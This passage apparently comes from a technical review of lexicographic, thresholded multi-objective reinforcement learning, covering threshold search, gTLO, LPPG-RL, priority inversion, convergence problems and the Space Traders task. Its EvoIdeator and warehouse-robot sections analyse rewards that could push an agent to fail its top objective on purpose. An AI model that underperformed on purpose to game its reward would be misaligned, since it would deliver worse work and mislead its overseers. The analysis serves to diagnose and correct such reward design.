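To show that a threshold is unattainable, the designer needs an upper limit on the return that holds for every policy. A planning algorithm can calculate one from a model that includes the transition probabilities, and sometimes simple arithmetic is enough. If no step gives a reward above 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no policy can achieve a return above 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The designer can therefore rule out a threshold of 120 without any training, but this limit doesn't show whether a threshold of 95 is attainable.

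The same uncertainty affects the search for thresholds that the agent can meet together. Tercan and Prabhu note that the order of the thresholds doesn't matter when the agent can meet them all at once. A ranked problem with K objectives therefore reduces to finding the largest k for which the agent can meet the first k thresholds together. Testing each k is an ordinary constrained problem, and adding thresholds one at a time takes up to K − 1 tests.

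Halving the range at each test is a faster way to find how many thresholds, counting from the first, an agent can meet together. This works because an agent that can meet the first eight thresholds together can also meet the first seven. With 15 thresholds, the designer tests the first eight, then the first 12 if the agent can meet those eight or the first four if it can't, and finishes after four tests instead of up to 15.

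Repeating each failed test makes the difference larger. If the designer allows six runs before rejecting a combination, a one-by-one search could take 90 runs and a halving search 24. Fewer tests also mean fewer chances of a false rejection. If the agent can meet all 15 thresholds and each test has the 5 per cent error rate from the maze, the one-by-one search has about an even chance of stopping too early, compared with about 17 per cent for halving. The dynamic method needs no separate tests because its thresholds move as the agents learn, but it replaces each threshold before giving it a full trial.

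If the top threshold is unattainable, k is zero. The designer then knows from the search that the threshold is too high, but not how far to lower it, and still has to estimate M by training on the top objective alone.

### Training one network for many thresholds

The designer can also postpone choosing a threshold. Vamplew and his colleagues had shown by 2011 that running TLQ repeatedly with different thresholds produces policies with different trade-offs, but each run starts learning from scratch. Dornheim objects that this is practical only if there are few good policies and the designer already knows roughly where they lie.

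His own method, gTLO (2022), trains a single neural network for the whole range. The network takes the state and the thresholds as input and estimates a separate Q-value for each objective. To choose an action, the agent clips those values at the thresholds, as in TLQ.

The agent can then pursue a threshold of 5 in one episode and 8 in the next, and what it learns about the environment with one threshold can help with another. Similar methods already existed for weighted sums. Dornheim cites work by Castelletti and colleagues in which a shared model needed less data than separate runs when there were more than five sets of weights.

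For the warehouse robot, a perfectly trained network of this kind would give the designer the following choices:

| Threshold given to the network | Safety achieved | Parcels per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 120 |
| 7.9 | 7.9 | 100 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 |

The achieved safety stops rising at 8, which suggests that higher thresholds are unattainable. A single training run with a threshold of 10 would not have revealed this, because the robot behaves the same way at 8, 9 and 10. The designer can also see that gaining the last 0.1 of safety means giving up 100 parcels, and can decide whether to accept that trade-off, rather than having an automatic rule make the decision unnoticed.

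The levelling off is still only suggestive evidence. If the network never learned the policy that scores 8, safety would level off at 7.9, and the table would look just as convincing. gTLO also selects actions by comparing Q-values with thresholds, and Dornheim limits the method to tasks of finite length.

He tested it on an image-based version of Deep Sea Treasure and on a manufacturing problem in which the agent controls the force holding a metal sheet in place while a press shapes it. He describes the results as promising. Both tests fit the case where a designer wants to compare trade-offs after training. An agent that must revise its threshold while in use would need some rule for choosing from the table.

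### Removing the thresholds

*LPPG-RL* (November 2025) rejects tuned thresholds. It criticises the projection algorithm of Tercan and Prabhu and the policy-based methods of Skalse and colleagues for requiring thresholds that fit the scale of the rewards. For example, multiplying every reward for an objective by 100 leaves the task unchanged, but a threshold of 10 must then become 1,000. The paper adds that the results are sensitive to the thresholds chosen.

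In place of a level to reach, LPPG-RL has a condition on the direction of learning. For a task with M objectives, each update works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and estimate a gradient gᵢ for each objective.
2. Draw a number N at random from 1 to M, each with equal probability.
3. Find the direction d closest to g_N that satisfies gᵢ · d ≥ 0 for every objective from 1 to N. A direction that meets this condition doesn't lower any of these objectives, as long as the step is very small.
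4. If the only solution is to stand still, reduce N by 1 and try again. Otherwise, change the policy a little in direction d.

The paper calls the random draw *subproblem exploration*. With four objectives, each is the initial target of a quarter of the updates, whether or not the agent has made progress on those above it. The agent never has to decide that an objective is good enough before starting on the next. A designer can permit a small loss by replacing the default zero in step 3 with a small negative number.

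In step 3, the agent must solve a geometric problem at every update. LPPG-RL uses Dykstra's projection, a method from the 1980s that corrects the direction for one objective after another while keeping track of earlier corrections. In the navigation task with one goal, this took 0.93 milliseconds on average, compared with 18.30 for the fastest of three general-purpose solvers. With ten goals, it took 5.33 milliseconds, compared with 41.46. With 100 goals, Dykstra's projection and the fastest general-purpose solver both took about 2,900 to 3,000 milliseconds. All the solvers found practically the same directions, so the choice of solver doesn't change what the agent learns.

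The random draw has more effect on behaviour. Without it, the agent did better on its fourth objective than on its third, which the paper traces to the early episodes. The agent had visited only a small part of the map, so its gradient estimates were biased, and some directions that harmed higher objectives appeared harmless. It then collected more experience near the lower-ranked goal, which reinforced the bias and left the area around the higher-ranked goal unexplored. A weak start can thus favour a secondary objective even when there is no threshold to lower. The draw counteracts this by repeatedly sending the agent back to its higher objectives, much like the robot that reserves some rounds for safety.

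In the navigation task with one goal, the full method averaged 98 for staying on the map. The paper attributes this score, slightly below perfect, to the random actions the agent still took to explore. The agent could satisfy every objective together in all the navigation tests, so they don't show what happens when it can't.

The update rule suggests that LPPG-RL may not stay at the best compromise between two objectives. For the functions F₁ and F₂ from the test of the projection algorithm, a threshold of −0.5 for F₁ puts the best compromise at about x = 0.35 and y = 0.39, where F₂ is −0.44. The gradients there point in opposite directions, roughly (−2.4, −0.4) for F₁ and (1.3, 0.2) for F₂. When LPPG-RL draws F₂, no step towards a higher F₂ satisfies the condition for F₁. When it draws F₁, it follows F₁'s gradient towards the origin. The agent therefore moves away from the compromise towards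 the maximum of F₁, where F₂ is −1.25.

Removing thresholds prevents the designer from setting one too high by mistake, but it also means the designer can't specify that −0.5 is enough. In this example, LPPG-RL ends up close to where the projection algorithm would with an unattainable threshold, maximising the top objective almost regardless of the effect on the other.

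## Letting lower-ranked objectives take over

An agent that can't reach its top threshold could also give up on that objective and pursue the next one. Whether this is sensible or a serious fault depends on what the designer meant by the threshold.

### Caps and pass marks

A threshold can be a *cap*, where every gain counts up to the threshold and none counts beyond it, or a *pass mark*, where falling short by a little is as bad as falling short by a lot.

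A cap suits the goal of reducing injuries, because if a warehouse aims for at most two injuries a year and the best it can achieve is four, four is still much better than nine. A traveller who reaches the gate a minute after it closes misses the flight, as does one who arrives an hour late, so a pass mark suits the goal of catching a flight. Pass marks are the norm in classical constraint satisfaction, a branch of computer science concerned with finding solutions that meet a list of conditions. Miguel and Shen explain that a solution either fully satisfies a classical constraint or fully violates it.

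For a policy with value u and a threshold τ, the two scores are

cap: min(u, τ)

pass mark: 1 if u ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

If at least one policy reaches the threshold τ, both scores select the same policies, because every policy at or above τ ties for first place and the secondary objectives break the tie. A designer who tests an agent only with attainable thresholds therefore can't tell from its behaviour which score it uses.

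When no policy reaches the threshold, a cap selects the policy with the highest value. A pass mark gives every policy a score of 0, so they tie and the choice depends on the secondary objective. The warehouse robot's policies A, B and C have safety scores of 8, 7.9 and 5 and deliver 0, 100 and 120 parcels, respectively.

| Safety threshold | Policy selected with a cap | Policy selected with a pass mark |
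|---|---|---|
| 5 | C | C |
| 7.9 | B | B |
| 8 | A | A |
| 8.01 | A | C |
| 10 | A | C |

When the threshold is a pass mark, raising it from 8 to 8.01 lowers the robot's safety score from 8 to 5. That is the right choice if every score below 8.01 is equally useless, but not if the score measures injuries to workers, because the lower score then means more injuries.

Many real goals fall between these cases. A traveller who can't catch the nine o'clock flight may still catch the one at eleven. The designer can express such a goal as a series of pass marks, each applying only if the one before it can't be reached. With pass marks of 10 and then 7.5, the robot would choose policy B, which reaches 7.5 and delivers more parcels than A.

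Random travel times complicate the flight example. Suppose the gate closes in 40 minutes. A taxi always takes 45 minutes, and a train is equally likely to take 30 or 70, for an average of 50. If the top objective is average travel time, neither option meets the threshold. A cap selects the taxi, which always misses the flight, and a pass mark selects whichever is cheaper. The traveller should instead set the reward to 1 for arriving on time and 0 otherwise, so that the expected return is the probability of catching the flight. The train then scores 0.5 and the taxi 0. Any increase in that probability matters, so the pass mark for a single trip becomes an objective the agent should keep raising. Giving up makes sense only if the probability is zero or too small to justify the cost of the trip.

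### A test for priority inversion

*Priority inversion* is behaviour that serves a lower-ranked objective when the agent could still have improved a higher-ranked one. The test is whether another available policy had a higher clipped value on the top objective. With a threshold of 10, policy C shows priority inversion because its clipped safety is only 5, while A's is 8.

Policy B also fails, by 0.1, because a lexicographic order ignores the size of the difference. An agent that uses slack therefore also inverts its priorities, but the designer has chosen to allow this.

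Clipping the value treats the threshold as a cap. If the threshold is instead a pass mark, policy C is an inversion only if another policy would have passed. No policy passes with a threshold of 10, so policy C is not an inversion.

The test also detects unintended inversions, such as when the undiscounted maze agent avoids penalties but never reaches its goal. Finding one better policy is enough to prove an inversion, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that no inversion exists.

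### Collisions at a busy junction

In a 2022 experiment, Skalse and colleagues trained agents to drive a simulated car through a junction in dense traffic. The first objective was to avoid collisions, each of which carried a penalty of 1, and the second was to reach the destination, which earned a reward of 10. Every algorithm, lexicographic or not, collided about as often as an agent that acted at random, but they all learned to earn more reward. The lexicographic algorithm LA2C earned roughly as much as ordinary algorithms without a safety constraint. Skalse and colleagues conclude that when the first objective is too difficult, their algorithms "fail gracefully" by optimising the second.

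Their lexicographic form of deep Q-learning, LDQN, can do this because of its slack, which in this task was 5 per cent of the best value. The invented values below count expected collisions as negative numbers, so the slack is 5 per cent of the best value's absolute size.

| | Network can't yet tell the actions apart | Network has learned the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| Keep speed | −0.81 | −0.70 |
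| Accelerate | −0.83 | −0.90 |
| Slack | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Lowest acceptable value | −0.84 | −0.42 |
| Acceptable actions | All three | Brake |

In the first column, all the actions pass the safety filter, so the agent chooses the one with the highest reward. The filter works the same way whether the actions are equally dangerous or the network has failed to learn the difference. Without slack, only braking would pass, because of a 0.01 difference that might be an error. An agent with a cap and an unattainable threshold would also let only braking pass, so it would not fail gracefully in this sense.

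LA2C adjusts its policy directly instead of filtering actions. It records the level of safety it has reached, then tries to raise the reward without letting safety fall more than a small tolerance below that level. A weight called a *Lagrange multiplier* enforces this limit, growing while safety is below it and shrinking towards zero while safety is above it. If training never improves on the random agent, the recorded level is about as low as the random agent's, and any policy that collides no more often than that is acceptable. Poor learning can therefore lower the safety standard, as it can with an adaptive threshold.

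The experiment doesn't show whether a safer policy was available. No agent found one, but this could be because the traffic made collisions unavoidable or because all the algorithms learned badly. Skalse and colleagues call the task challenging, not impossible. Poor learning is a plausible explanation because Li and Czarnecki's best driving agent collided far less often than their weighted-sum agent at another simulated junction, although the traffic and the available actions were different. A simple check would be to hand-code a driver that brakes whenever another car comes close and count its collisions. If it collided less often than the random agent, the trained agents had inverted their priorities.

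The constrained methods in the comparison add little evidence. One of them, RCPO, had to average at most one collision per episode. If an episode ends at the first collision, every policy satisfies this limit, so RCPO could optimize reward freely from the start.

"Gracefully" is a fair description if the comparison is with the random agent, since the trained agents collided about as often and reached their destination more often. But a car that crashes as often as a random driver is unusable, and a rising reward could mislead a designer who didn't also check the collisions. The designer also didn't decide which objective should give way. In the grid with unsafe squares, LDQN was the safest algorithm but got no reward, while at the junction it was no safer than chance and its reward rose. The filter's effect depends on how far apart the learned safety values are, not on whether the designer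 wanted a cap or a pass mark.

### Dropping a constraint

A method by Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya appears to abandon goals more deliberately. *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning* (2008) applies it to small mobile robots called Cyber Rodents, which had to avoid collisions, collect battery packs and "mate" by exchanging software. Rewards for these three tasks served as constraints. The robots maximised an *intrinsic reward* within those constraints, an additional signal meant to encourage useful exploration, such as approaching a battery pack in view.

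According to Tercan and Prabhu, when the method finds no direction that improves the objective and respects the constraints, it ignores the most violated constraints until it finds one. They object that a method for ranked objectives can't drop a constraint without considering its rank. The further a constraint was from being met, the more likely this rule would be to drop it. If safety were 2 points below its threshold and traffic rules only 0.5 below theirs (on comparable scales), the agent would drop safety first, even if safety ranked higher and could still improve.

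Uchibe and Doya, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards* (2009), describe the rule differently. After each episode, the method works as follows:

1. Find the *active* constraints, which are the ones that currently restrict the policy.
2. Remove from the objective's gradient any part that would change an active constraint, and add a correction that moves violated constraints back towards their required levels.
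3. If nothing remains of the objective's gradient, calculate a Lagrange multiplier for each active constraint. If none is negative, stop, because the policy is a solution. Otherwise, drop the constraint with the "maximum Lagrange multiplier" and repeat the calculation.

A multiplier measures how a constraint's gradient relates to the objective's, not how badly the policy violates the constraint. Suppose the only active constraint has the same gradient as the objective, so the same change would improve both. Step 2 removes this change because the step blocks movement in either direction along the constraint's gradient. The multiplier is then −1, and dropping the constraint lets both quantities rise. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the multiplier is +1, and the method stops without dropping anything. With one constraint, therefore, the rule never improves the objective at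 the constraint's expense.

With several constraints, it matters which one is dropped. The standard gradient projection method drops the constraint with the most negative multiplier, and a small step in the new direction then improves that constraint too. But "maximum" could literally mean the largest positive multiplier, and dropping the constraint with that multiplier would worsen that constraint. Even then, the loss might be temporary, because the method recalculates the active constraints after the next episode and the correction in step 2 can restore a violated one.

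Uchibe and Doya's constraints are also unranked, so dropping one can't invert a priority within their own problem. It could do so if a designer used the method for ranked goals.

Their experiments don't show what happens when the constraints are impossible to meet. In a test with three states, three actions and three constraints, the best policy met every constraint exactly. Over 20 runs, the full method met the constraints early and then found this policy. A simpler method followed the gradient of a constraint whenever one appeared violated, and the objective's gradient otherwise. It also met the constraints, but it rarely used the objective's gradient and failed to maximise the objective. Because the best policy had no margin, small errors in the estimates could repeatedly make a constraint look violated. Adding up all the rewards gave the highest intrinsic reward but violated one of the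 constraints.

The Cyber Rodents also show that a secondary objective may be of little use on its own. Without the constraints, they wandered about, and the 2008 paper calls maximising their intrinsic reward alone meaningless from the experimenters' point of view. An agent that gave up its top objective to pursue such a reward would keep acting without achieving anything useful.

### A reward for falling short

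*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write research proposals. A second model, the judge, marks each proposal pass or fail on nine items. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, awareness of risks and a sound method. The other four are secondary: layout, writing, innovation and length.

The paper describes its reward as lexicographic, with primary objectives that "must be satisfied before secondary ones are considered". If P is the number of primary items passed and S is the number of secondary items passed, the printed formula is

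reward = P, if P is at least 4

reward = P + S, otherwise

The secondary items therefore count only when the proposal falls short on the primary ones.

| Primary items passed | Secondary items passed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |

A perfect proposal earns 5, no more than a proposal that passes a single primary item and all the secondary ones. The highest possible reward is 7, for a proposal that fails two primary items. If the model corrects one of those failures, its reward drops to 4. The reward itself creates this priority inversion, because it ranks the worse proposal higher even when the better one is available.

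The training method would pass this error on to the model. It generates eight attempts at each task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. (Each attempt includes a draft and revisions whose rewards are added up, but this example uses a single draft for simplicity.) Suppose seven proposals pass three primary items and all four secondary ones, and the eighth also passes a fourth primary item. The first seven each get a reward of 7 and the eighth gets 4, so the average is 6.625. The eighth proposal is the best, but its reward is 2.625 below average, so training makes it less likely.

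The paper gives a reason for each part of the formula. Once a proposal passes nearly all the primary items, leaving out the secondary ones is supposed to keep them from diluting the signal. Before that, including them gives the model more ways to earn reward early in training. Both aims are reasonable, but the formula doesn't account for the drop at the point where the two parts meet. The paper mentions no published code, so training may have used a different formula from the printed one.

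The reported results are still good. Each model wrote proposals for 96 test questions, then revised them using a judge's comments. The table gives the share of revised proposals that passed each of the five primary items, and the average number of primary items passed per proposal, which is the sum of those shares.

| Model | Grounding | Feasibility | Problem | Risk | Method | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
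| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 2.68 |
| EvoIdeator | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 3.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 2.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 3.37 |

Training improved every primary item, and the small model beat the much larger Gemini 3 Flash on four of the five. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest sum, but it also scored the proposals, and the paper warns that it may have favoured its own.

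These results don't show that the hierarchy worked. The average of 3.17 is below 4, where the formula switches. If proposals scored similarly during training, which used a different judge, most earned P + S, which counts passed items and gives length as much weight as feasibility. Training on that count could improve the primary items even without ranking them above the others.

EvoIdeator's weaker results on innovation and length can be explained without a hierarchy, although the paper interprets them as the expected result of putting scientific rigour first. Its innovation score after revision was higher than before training, at 0.47 compared with 0.41. Its length score fell from 0.33 to 0.18, but all the models scored worse on length after revising their drafts, probably because responding to criticism adds text.

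The results also do not show that the model learned to fail on purpose. The incentive would produce an average slightly above 3, but models without this training also had difficulty with feasibility and risk. A better test would be to track, during training, how many proposals pass four or five primary items. If that number rose and then fell while proposals passing three became more common, the incentive would be a likely cause.

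A different formula could achieve both of the paper's aims:

reward = 5P + S

Since S is at most 4, passing one more primary item is always worth more than passing all the secondary items. A proposal with three primary and four secondary passes earns 19, while one with four primary and no secondary passes earns 20. Early in training, when the model passes few primary items, it still gains from passing secondary ones, but it can never gain by failing a primary item in order to pass more secondary ones.

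### Useful action and the incentive to fail

The best argument for letting a secondary objective take over is that continuing to pursue an unattainable primary objective can be wasteful. A traveller who has certainly missed the flight should stop paying extra for a fast taxi. In constraint satisfaction, Meseguer et al. note that treating every constraint as mandatory often makes a problem unsolvable, while ignoring the less essential ones leads to poor solutions. This supports relaxing some requirements, but it doesn't justify relaxing the most important one first.

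If the threshold is a cap, the agent never has to give up the top objective to make secondary objectives useful. They can still break ties, and slack gives them more influence while limiting the loss at each decision. If the threshold is a pass mark, the agent should give up once success is impossible, but it rarely knows when that is the case. If it gives up too early, it stops collecting the experience that might have shown it how to succeed. A designer who isn't sure which kind of threshold applies should compare the possible losses. With a threshold of 10, mistaking a pass mark for a cap means the robot handles 120 fewer parcels a day, while mistaking a cap for a pass mark lowers its safety from 8 to 5.

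A true pass mark always ranks a policy that passes above one that fails, so it doesn't reward failure as EvoIdeator's formula does. A weaker incentive to fail can remain if failure during an episode frees the agent from its top objective. Suppose the robot must have at least a 95 per cent chance of finishing the day without breaking anything. The quiet aisle gives it a 99 per cent chance and the busy aisle 96 per cent, so both are acceptable. The robot delivers 100 parcels on a day without breakages, but 120 in total on a day with one, because after a breakage it no longer has to be careful.

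quiet aisle: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 120 = 100.2 parcels

busy aisle: 0.96 × 100 + 0.04 × 120 = 100.8 parcels

The robot chooses the busy aisle, where it is four times as likely to break something, only because a breakage lets it deliver more. The designer can remove this incentive by giving no credit, in the choice of aisle, for parcels delivered on days with a breakage. The quiet aisle is then worth 99 parcels and the busy one 96. The robot can still make the best of the rest of the day after a breakage by using a separate set of values that applies only then.

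## Why the learned values may not settle

Capping the top objective, allowing slack and giving up on an unmet threshold all rely on learned action values. These values converge in ordinary Q-learning, but under a thresholded order some of them can keep changing, and the agent may keep switching between policies even though its environment stays the same.

### What ordinary Q-learning guarantees

The *Bellman operator* updates a table of action values by replacing each entry with the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The correct table is the operator's *fixed point*, the only table it leaves unchanged. A learning agent doesn't have the transition probabilities needed to apply the operator exactly, so it uses single observed steps instead. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes Q-learning as a random, data-driven version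 of applying the operator repeatedly.

The usual convergence proof needs two facts, which *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) sets out. The operator is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two tables closer together, and the noise from single steps averages out to zero. The proof then shows that the error eventually stays below smaller and smaller bounds. Suppose the error stays below 10 and the operator shrinks errors by a tenth. The error then moves towards 9 at most, and once the accumulated noise stays below 0.4, the error eventually falls below 9.8 and stays there. Repeating the argument from each new bound shows that the error goes to zero.

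The operator is a contraction because the maximums of two lists can't differ by more than the largest difference between matching entries, and discounting shrinks that difference. *Networked Restless Multi-Arm Bandits with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the standard proof evaluates the same action under both value tables. An algorithm that picks a nearly optimal action may pick a different one under each table, which leaves a difference that discounting doesn't shrink.

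The secondary values of a thresholded agent have the same problem. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the next state offers actions A and B, worth 0 and 100 on the secondary objective. In one table, both have a top value of 5, so they tie and the agent takes B. In another, B's top value is 4.99, so the agent takes A. The two tables differ by only 0.01, but after one update with a discount factor of 0.9, their secondary values for the action leading to this state differ by 0.9 × 100 = 90.

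### One objective after another

Gábor and colleagues acknowledged in 1998 that contraction arguments fail for the lexicographic order as a whole. They proposed to apply them to one objective at a time:

1. The top objective's updates depend only on its own values, so those values converge as usual.
2. The number of actions is finite, so the set of best actions in each state eventually stops changing.
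3. From then on, the second objective takes its maximum over a fixed set of actions, so its values converge too.
4. The same argument then applies to the third objective, and so on.

This assumes that there are finitely many actions and that, once the set of allowed actions is fixed, each objective's new values depend only on its own old values. The second step also requires that actions that tie in the end tie exactly after a finite number of updates.

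This can fail even without noise. In one example, the discount factor is 0.5, action A gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and action B gives a reward of 2 immediately and nothing afterwards. Both actions have a true value of 2. Starting from zero, repeated exact updates raise A's estimate to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, but never to 2, while B's estimate is 2 after the first update. The set of best actions therefore settles on B alone, even if A is much better on the second objective. A threshold of 1.9 solves the problem because A's estimate passes it at the fifth update, and the clipped values are equal from then on.

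Gábor and colleagues expected their argument to cover most learning algorithms, but they found an exception. Q-hat, an algorithm that rates actions by their worst outcome, can only lower its estimates. With one objective, this works if the estimates start too high. With two objectives, the agent may at first consider the wrong set of actions, which can push a secondary value permanently below its true level.

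Skalse and colleagues gave a convergence theorem in 2022 for agents that use a small slack, which they call a tolerance. It covers their lexicographic Q-learning and *SARSA*, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the action the agent actually takes next. The learned policy converges to a lexicographically optimal one if:

1. there are finitely many states and actions;
2. the rewards are bounded;
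3. every discount factor is below 1, or every policy is certain to reach an end state;
4. the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares don't, which also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often;
5. the slack is above zero but smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions, for every objective and state.

The fifth condition keeps small estimation errors from breaking ties. Suppose three actions are worth 5, 5 and 4.9, and the slack is 0.05. Once every estimate stays within 0.02 of the true value, the estimates for the two equal actions differ by at most 0.04, so both actions pass. The third action's estimate is at least 0.06 below the best one, so it fails, and the set of acceptable actions stops changing.

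Taken literally, the condition rules out ties, because two equal actions have a gap of zero and no slack is smaller than zero. Skalse and colleagues presumably mean the smallest nonzero gap. They call the condition "quite strong", since a designer generally can't work out the limit before training. They also note that the 1998 algorithm is the same as theirs with a slack of zero, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

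### How the position of the threshold affects ties

The theorem covers slack but not fixed thresholds. With a fixed threshold, whether the agent's choices are stable depends on where its action values lie relative to the threshold. In most later versions, the agent learns unclipped values and clips them only when it chooses an action. Its values for the top-priority objective then follow ordinary Q-learning regardless of the threshold and converge under the usual conditions, but its choice between actions may not settle.

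Suppose actions A and B are both truly worth 5 on the top objective, but the agent currently estimates them at 5.01 and 4.99. A is worth 0 on the secondary objective and B is worth 100.

| Threshold | Clipped value of A | Clipped value of B | Choice | Secondary value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.01 | 4.99 | A | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.99 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | B | 100 |

Because the threshold of 10 is unattainable, clipping never changes the estimates and so creates no ties. The agent gives up 100 on the secondary objective for an apparent lead of 0.02 that comes only from estimation error. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the agent picks B only half the time.

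A threshold of 5 equals the best achievable value, so noise moves both actions in and out of the acceptable set. The agent picks B whenever B's estimate reaches 5, which happens half of the time. It also picks B when both estimates fall short and B's is higher, which happens another eighth of the time, for a total of 62.5 per cent. With a threshold of 4, both actions pass unless an error exceeds 1, so the tie is stable and the agent picks B.

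More training doesn't necessarily help in the first two cases. If all the errors shrink to a tenth of their size, the top values are closer to 5, but chance still determines which estimate is higher. Whenever the order changes, the secondary value passed back from this state to earlier ones jumps between 0 and 100.

An unattainable threshold is therefore a problem mainly when several actions are equally good on the top objective. For example, if several routes each break one rule, an agent with a limit of zero broken rules can pick the fastest of them only if their learned values tie. A slack of 0.05 would restore the tie in the table, but the concessions it allows can add up over an episode. If one action is clearly the best on the top objective, small errors don't affect the choice, and a threshold far out of reach gives stable behaviour.

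### Updating towards what the agent really does

Even values that converge may describe a policy the agent doesn't follow. In the small maze, the value of pushing against the wall beside the goal is correct only if the agent then steps into the goal, but a thresholded agent may push again. Tercan and Prabhu tried to correct this overestimate by switching to SARSA, so that the values would reflect the agent's real behaviour.

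The attempt failed, and the policy kept oscillating in their experiments. They trace this to a condition in SARSA's convergence proof, which requires the agent to eventually always take the highest-valued action. A thresholded agent deliberately doesn't do this for its top objective when several actions pass the threshold. Skalse and colleagues' theorem can include SARSA because their slack is too small to let the agent take an action that is worse on the top objective.

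Tercan and Prabhu's next idea, *informed targets*, was to update the top objective's value using the action the agent would take if it followed its ranking correctly. With two objectives, this is the action with the best secondary value among those that pass the top objective's filter. The agent may take a different action while exploring.

This makes the agent reach the goal, but the values start to cycle. Suppose the agent is in the square beside the goal, with a reward of 10, a discount factor of 0.9, a threshold of 8 and a learning rate of 0.5. Neither stepping into the goal nor pushing incurs a penalty, so the two actions tie. Suppose also that the agent breaks the tie in favour of pushing, which has a current estimate of 7.40.

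| Update | Estimate for pushing | Does it pass the filter? | Update target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.40 | No | 0.9 × 10 = 9.00 | 8.20 |
| 2 | 8.20 | Yes | 0.9 × 8.20 = 7.38 | 7.79 |
| 3 | 7.79 | No | 0.9 × 10 = 9.00 | 8.40 |
| 4 | 8.40 | Yes | 0.9 × 8.40 = 7.56 | 7.98 |
| 5 | 7.98 | No | 0.9 × 10 = 9.00 | 8.49 |

While pushing fails the filter, the agent would step into the goal on its next move, so the target is 9 and the estimate rises. Once the estimate passes 8, the agent would push again, so the target is 0.9 times the estimate. The estimate then falls until pushing fails the filter, and the cycle repeats.

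A smaller learning rate makes the estimate swing less, but the estimate still crosses the threshold. If the learning rate shrinks towards zero, the estimate settles near the threshold of 8, although pushing once and then stepping in is worth 9 and pushing forever is worth 0.

Tercan and Prabhu suggest a buffer, which makes the filter in the update more lenient than the one that chooses actions. With a buffer of 0.5 and a small learning rate, the estimate cycles around 7.5 and never reaches 8, so the agent always steps into the goal. But they warn that the resulting policy may not be the best one, depending on the initial values. They worked out the method only for two objectives, and it doesn't solve the longer maze, where one threshold can't suit both early and late detours.

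Tercan and Prabhu also tried keeping the updates the same and changing how the agent chooses actions. After filtering actions by both objectives, the agent takes the remaining one with the highest value for the top objective. Beside the goal, it steps in, because that is worth 10 and the alternative is worth 9. But at the start of the maze, pushing against the bottom wall is worth 8.1 and the detour is worth 7.29. With a top threshold of 7.29, both actions pass and neither incurs a penalty, so this rule would choose the wall. They found the method highly sensitive to its two thresholds.

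### Space Traders

A thresholded agent can choose badly when outcomes are random, even if its estimates are exact. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported that agents with a separate value for each objective may miss the best policy when transitions are random. They may even converge to a policy that is worse than another on one objective and no better on the rest.

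Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021), in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, compared tasks with and without randomness. In Deep Sea Treasure, which has no randomness, they set a limit of 16 steps. An agent that took its past steps into account found the best policy, which reaches a treasure of 50 in 14 steps. An agent that ignored its past steps would be directly above that treasure after 13 steps, but carry on to a treasure of 124 because it was only six steps away, and so exceed the limit. It therefore learned that the route took too long and settled for small treasures near the shore.

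Remembering past reward isn't enough in the same paper's Space Traders task, where the transitions between states are random. A trader flies from planet A to planet B with a shipment and returns with the payment. Each flight can be indirect, direct or by teleport.

| Flight | Chance of success | Average time from A | Average time from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1.00 | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 0.90 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
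| Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The top objective is to return safely, with a success probability threshold of 0.88, and the secondary objective is to save time. The best policy is to fly out directly and return indirectly, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time. It takes 14.5 units of time on average because the trader makes the return flight only if the outbound flight succeeds.

A thresholded agent tends to learn the reverse. At planet B, it has received no reward yet, whichever way it came. A direct return has a 0.90 chance of success, which meets the threshold, and is faster than an indirect one, so the agent always returns directly. To keep the overall chance above 0.88, it must then fly out indirectly. This policy also succeeds 90 per cent of the time but takes 19.9 units.

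An agent at planet B that looks only at its current state and its own past rewards can't take into account the trips that failed in other episodes. If the trader flies out directly, a tenth of all trips fail before reaching planet B, and a direct return would lower the overall chance of success to 0.81.

In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 20 training runs of 20,000 episodes each. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, one run ended with the best policy, 13 with its reverse and four with two indirect flights. The other two ended with a policy that succeeds only 85 per cent of the time.

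To isolate the effect of noise, they repeated the runs with a learning rate that fell steadily to zero. All 20 then ended with the reverse policy. Noise therefore explains why the results varied, including the one correct run, but not why the agent usually chose wrongly.

They tested three remedies:

- **A changed reward.** The top objective also gives −1 for a failed flight, which moves the equivalent threshold to 0.76. After a direct outward flight, the agent's expected reward so far is −0.1. A direct return adds 0.8 and an indirect one adds 1, so only the indirect return passes.
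- **Statistics from all episodes.** The agent estimates how often it reaches each state and what it earns in the episodes that don't reach it, and includes both when it judges an action.
- **Choosing a whole policy.** The agent picks one of the nine possible policies before it starts and learns a value for each.

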